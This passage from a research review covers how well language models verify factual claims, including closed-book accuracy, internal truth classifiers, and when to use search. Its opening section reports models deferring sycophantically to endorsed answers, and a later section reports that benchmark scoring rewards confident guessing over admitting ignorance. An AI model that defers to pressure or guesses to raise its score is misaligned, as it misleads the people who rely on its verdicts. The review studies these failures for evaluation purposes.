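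A model that judges another model's work may also be biased towards approval. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that models checking feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found that, in conversations between people and chatbots, showing models the previous exchange reduced their ability to detect false answers more often than it improved it. Most of the reductions were slight, though, and one model, Qwen-3-32B, did better with the extra context.

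The steadiness of the commercial models may not extend to other kinds of pressure. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models exam questions with a statement endorsing a different answer from the one the model would otherwise give. Sonnet 5 adopted the endorsed answer 78% of the time when the user endorsed it and 98% of the time when a source described as reliable did, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. The endorsed answer was correct in half of the questions, so a high rate is not simply a fault, and Opus 5 also kept wrong answers when the endorsed one was correct. Sonnet 5 barely reacted to the chatbot's answer in JSFactCheckBench, where the prompt warned against relying on it, but a user who writes "I'm fairly sure this is true" might influence it much more.

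Asking a chatbot to check its own last reply is different again, because any error then appears in the model's own words. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserted the same errors either as the user's words or as the model's. The 14 open non-reasoning models it tested often corrected the user's errors but missed identical ones in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge needed to correct their own errors. For a small open model, the simplest precaution is to rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone and check it in a new conversation, without the answer it came from.

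### Stating the date

Answers to 39 of the 85 questions can change over time, so a label on a claim that answers one of them means little without a date. For example, whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app could change within months, unlike whether drinking baking soda cures cancer.

Old labels are also hard to update automatically. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes a system that searches for current answers to time-sensitive benchmark questions. When people checked 105 of its answers, about 90% matched the evidence it had found, so about one updated label in ten would still be doubtful.

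Niwa and colleagues put the reference date at the top of the prompt and told the models to judge the claim as of that date, not as of their training data. Without evidence, a model may be unable to do this. If its training ended in mid-2025 and the reference date is February 2026, the date alone gives it no information about what changed in between. It can at most consider whether the fact is likely to have changed, and answer NEI if so.

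The date made little difference to the closed-book scores. Five of the six fell by at most 0.026, and GPT-5.1's rose by 0.008. The largest change in any version of the test was a gain of 0.063 for Llama-3.1-Swallow when it had extracts from several pages. Scores for three of the open models changed significantly in at least one version, and Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models may link some of their stored knowledge to time.

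The changes may only reflect the models' sensitivity to small edits to the prompt. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied only the date in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation) and tested nine open models on questions whose answers do not depend on time. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the best and worst dates of 2024 differed by an average of 2.5 points and by as much as 6. No date was consistently better than another, so the models seem to react to any small change in the prompt. Adding one date would usually have a smaller effect than the gap between a year's best and worst dates, but most of the changes on JSFactCheckBench were also smaller.

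GPT-5.1 may have received a date even in the test meant to omit it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that OpenAI's servers give the same version of the model the current date even when the user supplies no system prompt. If that happened here, the test compared GPT-5.1's answers given the date of the experiment with its answers given the reference date, and a small difference would be unsurprising.

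### Direct answers and side details

An error in the direct answer to a question does more harm than an error in a supplementary detail. In the ambulance example, the false statement about the fee is the direct answer, and the telephone number is supplementary. The annotators marked about a quarter of all claims as direct answers and about two thirds as supplementary.

All six models were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three of them, including Sonnet 5, which was right on 67% of direct answers and 77% of supplementary claims. The two groups have almost the same mix of labels, so a tendency to favour one verdict cannot explain the gap. Direct answers may be harder because they concern the rumour itself rather than its general background.

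Niwa and colleagues supplied the text of the relevant web page when they measured this gap, so their test was not closed-book. The gap might be larger for a model working from memory if the rumours concern obscure matters, or smaller if the training data contain many articles debunking the rumours.

### News stories written by models

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, studied longer texts. They had models assess, with and without search results, claims from news stories that language models had written. The stories came from deliberately inconsistent scenarios, so they contained errors by design, unlike the answers in JSFactCheckBench.

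The models did better on national and international news than on local news, and better on lasting facts than on changing ones. They also verified true claims more successfully than false ones, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards "false" on VeriTaS.

Yao and colleagues suspect that the training data cover the easier kinds of claim better. If Varnholm, the invented town from the earlier examples, were real, many documents written over many years might mention that it lies on a river. A council vote to close its swimming pool might appear in one local newspaper, and later reports could change the story within days. A model trained before the vote would have no data about it, and one trained afterwards might still have been trained without the only article.

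False local claims are especially hard to reject because a lack of reports is weak evidence against them, whereas it would be strong evidence against a claim that a prime minister had been shot. Suppose a model would recall only 5% of council votes, and a claimed vote is initially as likely as not to have taken place. If the model recalls nothing about it, the probability that it took place falls only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

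Search reduced the number of claims that the models could not assess but increased the number they assessed wrongly. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On the squared-error scale of Rothermel and colleagues, a confident verdict that is the opposite of the correct one carries four times the penalty of an undecided answer, so search helps only if it removes more than four undecided answers for every wrong verdict it adds. If search let a model settle ten more claims, the model would score better with two wrong verdicts among them but worse with three.

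Yao and colleagues attribute part of the rise in errors to irrelevant or low-quality search results. A search for an invented council vote may find a real vote in another town, or an older one in the same town, and a model can mistake either for confirmation or contradiction. JSFactCheckBench mostly avoids this problem because, when the annotators had cited a page, every version with evidence included the passage they relied on. Its gains from evidence are therefore closer to what a model could achieve with a very good search engine than with an ordinary one.

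## Reading truth judgements from a model's internal signals

The tests described so far scored what models wrote. Before a model writes a verdict, it computes many numbers, and some of these may separate true claims from false ones better than the verdict does. If so, the numbers contain information that the written verdict leaves out, and a fact-checker could use it to get better closed-book verdicts from the same model. Anyone who runs an open model can inspect all its numbers, but commercial services reveal at most the probabilities of the words the model might write next, and some do not reveal those.

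### Three signals

The easiest signal to obtain is the probability the model gives to the word "true", which researchers call P(True). At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose a prompt asks whether a claim is true or false, and the model gives 0.55 to "True" and 0.35 to "False". It will probably write "True", as it would if the probability were 0.99, so the probability shows how close the decision was when the written answer does not. Dividing P(True) by the combined probability of the two answers removes the effect of any other words the model might have written. In this example, the result is 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61.

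A model can also score a claim without being asked whether it is true. One such score is the claim's likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A three-token claim with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.01. Likelihood tends to fall as claims get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Both scores depend on how common the wording is as well as on whether the claim is true.

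The remaining signal comes from the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Researchers record the hidden states as the model reads true and false statements, then train a small classifier to predict the labels from them, leaving the language model unchanged. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced SAPLMA, an influential classifier of this kind that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. It uses the hidden state of the last token in one layer. With Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right on 83% of statements about topics left out of its training, while prompting with a few labelled examples gave about 54%. The statements were unusually easy, so this gap may overstate how much the model knows but does not express.

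### How INTRA works

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, designed a classifier called INTRA that uses all the tokens and several layers. It scores a claim in four steps:

1. The model reads the claim as if it were its own reply to the instruction "Generate true statement".
2. In each layer, INTRA combines the tokens' hidden states *h*ᵢ into a weighted average, *h* = Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢ. The weights are αᵢ = exp(θ·*h*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ·*h*ₖ), where θ is a list of numbers learned in training. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", for example, "Paris" might get a large weight.
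3. A linear classifier turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*W*·*h*)), where *W* is another learned list.
4. INTRA puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, written *q*(*p*), and adds them up with learned weights. The final score is Σₗ βₗ*q*(*p*ₗ) + *b*.

The sum covers only the middle third of the model's layers (11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B). This worked better than using all layers, and much better than using only the first or last few.

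The training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and a larger Llama model rewrote each question and its answer as a claim. The team fit θ and *W* on one part of this data and the layer weights on the rest. No entity or question template in the training claims appeared in the PopQA test.

### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

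Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on three small models. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked true claims above false ones. The table shows the average AUROC over nine datasets for some of the methods. "Asking" means prompting the model with ten worked examples and requesting a brief explanation, then a verdict.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4 mini | Milliseconds per claim |
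|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the claim | 0.716 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 30 |
| SAPLMA | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 | 31 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 56 |
| Asking | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 250 |
| Asking, with search | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 950 |

INTRA had the best average score of the methods that used these models without search, at 0.733 across the three models, compared with 0.720 for asking the models for a verdict. On Phi-4 mini, however, two simpler classifiers beat it, scoring about 0.73. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.840 when asked for a verdict.

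INTRA's lead depends on PopQA, the source of its training claims. On the other eight datasets, its average AUROC over the three models works out at 0.717, compared with 0.726 for asking the models directly. The prompt requested only "TRUE" or "FALSE", so many claims tied. Ties usually lower AUROC, so the comparison may understate how well asking worked. On claims unlike its training material, INTRA was faster than asking but revealed little knowledge that was missing from the written verdicts.

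INTRA had more trouble with new kinds of claim than with rare facts. It led in all five popularity groups of PopQA, including the most obscure, whereas likelihood did badly on the rarest entities. On a separate set of claims about subjects missing from Wikipedia, INTRA matched asking the model on Llama and was about five points ahead on the other two models. But with Phi-4 mini, it was 14 points behind asking the model on CounterFact, a set of short factual statements paired with altered versions.

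Only two of the nine datasets, AVeriTeC and X-Fact, contain claims that fact-checkers have examined. The next table gives the AUROC range across the three small models.

| | AVeriTeC | X-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.56–0.67 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Asking | 0.53–0.63 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Asking, with search | 0.72–0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0.77 | 0.63 |

INTRA was not far above chance on either set. Search clearly improved Llama's written verdicts only on these two datasets. Some of that gain may come from search results that contained the published fact-check, but the gain still suggests that checking claims in public circulation depends more on outside evidence than checking encyclopedic claims does.

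Only five of X-Fact's 25 languages had enough claims for separate results, and the best method differed in nearly every one. INTRA was best in Georgian, with an AUROC of 0.64, and methods based on token probabilities were best in Indonesian, Romanian, Tamil and Portuguese. Asking the model led to refusals or similar replies for up to 58% of non-English inputs.

### Comparing two likelihoods

The likelihood a model assigns to a claim reflects how familiar the wording is as well as whether the claim is true. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by measuring the claim's likelihood twice, once after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same words with "false" in place of "true". The claim's wording should affect both likelihoods about equally, so their difference should mostly reflect truth.

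If *q*₁ is the claim's likelihood after "true" and *q*₀ its likelihood after "false", the evidence for the claim is *E* = log *q*₁ − log *q*₀. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*E* + *a*))), where *a* is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false claims in the material. If the two are equally common, *a* is zero.

The table applies the method to two claims with invented numbers, using the average log-probability per token, as Srey and colleagues do by default.

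| | After "true" | After "false" | *E* | Probability true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaduz is the capital of Liechtenstein | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 43% |

The false claim about Sydney would rank above the claim about Vaduz if they were compared only by likelihood after "true", because −1.5 is greater than −2.0. The contrast ranks them correctly. Averaging per token also keeps the probabilities close to 50%. If the claim about Vaduz has ten tokens, its total difference is 6.0, and applying Bayes' rule to that total would give a probability above 99%.

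The share of false claims also affects the result. If 80% of the claims were false, *a* would be log(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, and the two probabilities would fall to 31% and 16%. Their order would stay the same, but a fixed cut-off of 50% would now reject both claims. In the study's test, calibration error rose from about 0.1 on balanced sets of claims to 0.4 on extremely uneven ones. Giving the method the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04. This correction would matter for fact-checkers' archives, where most claims are false, but nobody knows the share for a new stream of rumours.

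Srey and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the calibration error. Suppose the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same average and the same standard deviation *s*, their correlation is *r*, and the assumed share of true claims is correct. The calibration error is then at most *s*√(1 − *r*) / (2√2). With *s* = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The limit falls as the correlation rises because shared errors cancel.

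The team tested the method on 48,680 short factual statements in eight languages, using 12 base models with up to 14 billion parameters and a version of each trained to follow instructions. The mean AUROC was 0.689, above the 0.631 for likelihood after "true" alone, but no better than the 0.694 for P(True) divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Mean calibration error was lower, at 0.115 compared with 0.206.

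That better calibration is partly misleading. The method had its lowest calibration errors, about 0.06, in Hindi and Thai, but its AUROC in those languages was only 0.58 and 0.60, so most of its answers must have been close to 50% and therefore uninformative. In the other six languages, simple sequence probability had a lower calibration error.

Another experiment suggests that some of the missing ability in Hindi was recoverable. Qwen-3.5-4B was trained to give Hindi statements the same value of *E* as their English translations, without using any Hindi truth labels. On held-out statements, AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English.

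### The gap between internal and expressed knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested for hidden knowledge more directly. They pair correct answers with incorrect ones and measure a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. External scores may use only token probabilities, while internal scores may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score does better than every external one.

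They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| | Likelihood of the answer | P(True) | Hidden-state classifier |
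|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The classifier ranked every pair correctly, although Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Averaged over the questions, the classifier's score was 57% higher than the best external score for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama 3 8B. The average gap across these two models and Mistral 7B was 40%. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

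Part of the gap may come from the classifier's training on labelled answers to other questions of the same four kinds, which the external scores did not have. INTRA had a similar advantage on PopQA but lost it on other material.

A classifier can also rank answers well and still misjudge whether a particular claim is true. In the Volvo example, the classifier scored every answer below 0.5, so a checker that used 0.5 as its cut-off would have rejected the true claim that Volvo Buses makes the B58. A fact-checker usually has one claim to judge and no rival answers to compare it with. The knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found would help only if someone first turned the claim into a set of alternatives, such as several places where a photograph might have been taken.

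### Deciding when to search

Internal signals could also save money by limiting search to the claims that need it. In January 2026, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* proposed a system that selects those claims using two scores.

Certainty is usually the difference between the total probability of words meaning "true" and the total probability of words meaning "false". If those totals are 0.55 and 0.35, certainty is 0.20. If the two most likely words express the same verdict, the system sets certainty to 1. To measure consistency, the system has the model write one set of reasons assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. A separate language program estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. For example, a model that knows Australia's capital should mention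 Canberra under both assumptions.

| | Consistent reasons | Contradictory reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Answer without search | Search for the point in dispute |
| **Low certainty** | Identify what is missing, then search | Search in several rounds |

With GPT-4o, this system had higher F1 scores than FIRE, an earlier system that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or search again. On false claims, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62 on SciFact (scientific claims), from 0.63 to 0.68 on a set of claims written by language models, and from 0.66 to 0.76 on HoVER, whose claims combine several facts. The SciFact and HoVER samples had fewer than 200 claims each, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The paper does not report how many searches the system avoided.

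The token probabilities contributed less than the system's name suggests. Certainty alone was better calibrated than stated confidence in only 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and consistency alone was better calibrated than the combined score in 9.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, April 2026) describes a system that starts from a supplied document. It splits a claim into small facts, and a checking model estimates the probability that the document supports each one. The system searches the web only for facts with a probability between 0.25 and 0.80. On 300 biomedical claims, F1 was 66.7% with this selective search and 62.0% with no search. The paper reports that "only a minority" of facts triggered a search but gives no figure. Because the probability measures whether a document supports a fact, the results do not show how well a model's stored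 knowledge could be used to decide when to search.

Skipping searches need not reduce accuracy. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that forcing FIRE to search more raised its cost without making it more accurate. The same paper cites a finding that a search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia. A newsroom may therefore be able to skip fewer searches safely than tests on encyclopedic claims suggest. Skipping a search is dangerous when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong verdict. If GPT-4o's token probabilities had been as one-sided as its written answer about the shooting of Robert Fico, and its reasons had been consistent, the January system would have skipped the search that could correct that answer.

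### How much real disinformation the tests contain

Very few of these tests used claims from public debate. Of the 52,668 claims used to evaluate INTRA, 349 came from AVeriTeC and 1,131 from X-Fact, together less than 3%. Srey and colleagues used only encyclopedic statements, and Gekhman and colleagues only facts from Wikidata, a public database. None of the January system's datasets contained news or disinformation. One of Vinod's three datasets, Climate-FEVER, consists of real claims about the climate. Claims from fact-checkers are not all disinformation either. Some are true, and others are honest mistakes.

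In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) used only real claims, from AVeriTeC, the PolitiFact collection LIAR, and FACTors, a large archive of fact-checking reports. They gave 11 small models each training claim twice, once followed by the answer "True" and once by "False". They took the average difference between the two hidden states as a direction, then trained a small classifier to label claims by their position along it.

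On LIAR, with its six ratings merged into two, the method raised accuracy from 57% with a direct prompt to 79% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 46% to 73% for Llama 3.2 1B. It did at least as well as prompting on FACTors but had more limited success on AVeriTeC. The team attributes the weaker result to AVeriTeC's labels, which depend on evidence. Each test had only 100 claims, but the gains on LIAR are too large to be due to chance.

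It is less clear that the gains came from knowledge. The classifier trained on 200 labelled claims from the same collection, so it could have learned the typical subjects and wording of false PolitiFact claims. GPT-3, which is far larger, got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right with two labels, so much of the one-billion-parameter model's 73% may come from these cues. Training on one collection and testing on another from a different period and country would help to settle this.

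### Truth, plausibility and familiarity

The same doubt applies to hidden-state classifiers in general. A classifier that separates true statements from false ones may have learned to detect some other property that usually goes with truth, such as plausibility. The statements used for SAPLMA made this easy, because random substitution produced most of the false ones, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

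Servedio and colleagues built a harder test by choosing false statements to which the model assigned a high likelihood. They dropped facts for which the true statement had a low likelihood, because the model had probably not learned them. They also made statements from models' answers to questions. The results only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and classifiers had difficulty with the model-generated statements.

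Their reproduction of an older test shows that such a classifier can fail by calling too many sentences true, even when it ranks them with some success. On 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7B, a classifier using its last layer had an AUROC of 0.77, but its accuracy at the usual cut-off of 0.5 was only 64%. Moving the cut-off to about 0.89 raised accuracy to 73%. Someone applying the classifier to new rumours would need labelled examples to find the right cut-off.

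A classifier trained only on affirmative sentences might treat a false negated sentence, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", differently from other false claims. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), earlier work found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

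Familiarity is harder to rule out for news. A rumour about a film star involves a name that appears thousands of times in the model's training data, while a true report about a town council may contain only unfamiliar names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that familiarity with an entity and factual reliability are separable in a model's internal signals, so a classifier trained on one does not necessarily measure the other. Gekhman and colleagues caution that success on single statements may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than knowledge of the right answer. A fact-checker can treat such uncertainty as a useful warning, but not as a reason to call a claim false.

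Some evidence favours the classifiers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested them on falsehoods that people of past eras believed. The direction separating these from falsehoods nobody had believed was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The two should have been similar if the truth direction measured only how believable a statement was. The paper still warns that its truth classifier may track coherence or likelihood, even though it worked well on other datasets. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a classifier can learn the labelling task itself instead of revealing information the model already represents.

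The most troubling test for disinformation is *Believe It or Not* (2025), in which researchers deliberately gave models false facts, either in the prompt or through training. Classifiers trained to detect truth often rated these facts as true. The test format may explain part of this result, because the classifiers also rated many of the false statements as true in the original model when they appeared as multiple-choice questions or chats. A hoax that appears in thousands of training documents could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, and both the classifier and the model's written verdict would then label the hoax as true.

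## Why training knowledge limits fact-checking

Prompts, reasoning and classifiers can only draw on what a model learned in training. From this follows an argument that closed-book verification has a ceiling:

1. Most claims have a deciding fact, which settles whether the claim is true.
2. A model may not hold that fact. The event may have happened after the training cutoff, or the training text may have mentioned it too rarely. The fact may also never have appeared in text at all, such as where somebody took an unpublished photograph.
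3. Without the deciding fact, the model can only judge how plausible the claim is.
4. Plausibility is a weak guide to news. People who spread disinformation choose stories that their audience will believe, while many true events make the news because nobody expected them.

If all four premises hold, better reasoning cannot bring a model's accuracy on unfamiliar claims up to its accuracy on familiar ones.

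### The ceiling as a formula

Let *k* be the share of claims whose deciding fact the model holds, *r* its accuracy on those claims, and *g* its accuracy when it guesses from plausibility. Its overall accuracy *A* is then:

*A* = *k·r* + (1 − *k*)·*g*

Suppose *r* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.6. If the model holds the deciding fact for 60% of the claims, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81. If it holds the fact for only 20%, its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67. The table also shows the percentage accuracy the model would have with perfect recall or better guessing.

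| Share of facts held (*k*) | *r* = 0.95, *g* = 0.6 | Perfect recall (*r* = 1) | Better guessing (*g* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67 | 68 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 81 | 84 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 96 | 93.5 |

Perfect recall adds only one point when *k* is 0.2 and three points when *k* is 0.6. Better guessing helps far more when the model holds few of the facts, so the argument depends heavily on a low *g*.

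For example, *g* could be 0.6 if half of the unfamiliar claims are true and the model accepts whatever sounds plausible. If 70% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones sound plausible, the model is right on 70% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, or 60% overall. If writers made 70% of the false claims sound plausible, *g* would fall to 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. If more false claims than true ones sounded plausible, *g* would fall below 0.5.

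The formula assumes that the model always answers true or false. A model that could detect when it lacked the deciding fact would do better to answer "don't know" in those cases. When *k* is 0.2, answering every claim with full confidence gives a mean squared error of 1.32 on the scale used by Rothermel and colleagues. Answering "don't know" whenever the fact is missing reduces the error to 0.84, but the model then gives a verdict on only a fifth of the claims.

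### How often a fact must appear

Researchers can rarely check how often a fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could do so in *NanoKnow* because they tested nanochat, a family of small models whose pre-training text is public. They searched its 97 million documents for the answers to two standard sets of questions, one that people had typed into Google and one written about Wikipedia passages. They then used a language model to discard documents that contained the words of an answer only by coincidence.

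When a search of the training text found no document with the answer, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered only 0.8% of the Google questions and 1.5% of the Wikipedia ones. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in at least 51 documents as on answers found in one to five. The best model answered only a quarter of the Google questions whose answers were in the training text, and the smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 1%.

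These percentages show that a model may not learn a fact even if it appears in the training text. A council vote covered by a single newspaper report would belong to the rarest group. The percentages are not estimates of fact-checking accuracy, because producing an answer is harder than judging a claim that already states it.

Much larger models store far more facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to a key detail, such as a name or date, and asked it to supply that detail. They then asked about the fact without the article, in both directions (for example, which band first played at a certain club, and at which club that band first played), using two wordings for each.

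GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. Obscure facts were only a few points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

These results challenge the idea that models simply lack rare facts. In the formula, a fact that a model has stored but cannot recall lowers *r* rather than *k*, as does knowledge that a classifier can find in the model's hidden states but that the model does not express. If *k* were 0.96, raising *r* from 0.75 to 1 would add 24 percentage points to overall accuracy.

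News claims are unlikely to have such a high *k*. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change over time, from a source that developers probably favour for training. Their test does not cover last week's events or stories that appeared only in a local newspaper. Recall may be less of a problem in fact-checking, because the claim supplies a possible answer. The models had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but in multiple-choice tests they recognised both equally well.

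### The theory of guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account of what a model does when it lacks a fact. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that the error rate of a base model (one that has only completed pre-training) is approximately bounded as follows:

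error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate on the test

The approximation is close when each question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

This imagined test closely resembles closed-book verification. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model cannot tell the true date from a false one. It therefore misjudges about half of the statements about that birthday, so *g* is about 0.5. The inequality then implies that the model is nearly always wrong when it writes a birthday for that person.

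The theory also estimates how often this happens, using Alan Turing's method for events missing from a sample. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

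News claims do not fully fit this theory. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 result assumes that all statements a model has not seen are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows limited differences. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for news. A report that a mayor has resigned is more likely to be true than a report that the mayor has walked on the Moon, even if the model has seen neither. Plausibility is therefore some evidence of whether a news claim is true, and *g* can be above 0.5 unless the false claims are as believable as the true ones.

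Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of declining to answer because of how they are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can never lower the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

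They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). Rothermel and colleagues' squared error also sets a threshold of 75%.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that a language model need not state falsehoods, since one could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Missing knowledge thus limits how many claims a model can settle, but it does not force the model to give wrong verdicts.

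### Claims that depend on several missing facts

When a claim combines several facts, *k* can fall quickly. If a model holds 70% of the relevant facts, and holding one is independent of holding another, it will hold both facts for 49% of two-fact claims and all four for 24% of four-fact claims. The model needs every fact to confirm a true claim, although one may be enough to reject a false one.

In *GraphCheck*, Jeon and Lee (2025) found closed-book scores close to chance on such claims. They tested FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022, on HoVER, a set of claims that each combine facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for direct prompting. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%.

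| | 2 articles | 3 articles | 4 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 49.6 | 51.5 | 48.9 |
| Documents found by search | 73.2 | 61.3 | 59.7 |
| Search plus the correct documents | 77.6 | 66.8 | 63.2 |

On a second dataset, EX-FEVER, the model scored about 55% without documents and 85–89% with the correct ones. The claims in EX-FEVER closely follow the wording of the articles, which makes the evidence easier to use.

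GraphCheck scored only 36.9% on claims that draw on four articles when it was given no documents. It splits a claim into small statements and accepts the claim only if it can confirm all of them. This strictness is useful when evidence is available, but without evidence, failing to confirm one statement is enough to make the system reject a true claim.

FLAN-T5-XL's age and size are part of the problem. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' closed-book accuracy on HoVER was 53–64%, which is higher than FLAN-T5-XL's but still low.

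However, the correct evidence raised these scores only to 61–65%, and Qwen3-32B gained just one point. Missing knowledge cannot fully explain the newer models' low scores on HoVER, since they also had trouble when given the evidence. FEVEROUS, whose claims draw on Wikipedia text and tables, fits the ceiling argument better. The same models scored 61–64% on it from memory and 76–82% with the evidence.

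### A small model with live search

If missing facts are the main obstacle, a small model with search should beat a much larger one without it. Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) made this comparison in *ClaimCheck*, using the same 500 AVeriTeC claims as Braun and colleagues. Their system runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model writes search queries, summarises each page, combines the summaries and decides whether to search again before it chooses a verdict. Like DEFAME, the system discards pages published after the claim.

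| | Evidence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | None | 53.2 |
| Always "refuted" | None | 61.0 |
| ClaimCheck with Qwen3-4B | Live search | 76.4 |

Without evidence, the small model was almost as accurate as GPT-4o, though both scored below the majority baseline. With search, the small model scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o. A larger version of the model, Qwen3-32B, scored 76.0% in the same system on a sample of 100 claims, so the larger size brought no clear benefit when search was available.

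The gap overstates what search alone contributed, because search results were of little use unless the model reasoned about them. When the team switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning throughout the system, accuracy on the 100-claim sample fell from 75% to 54%, about the same as the model's closed-book score on the full set.

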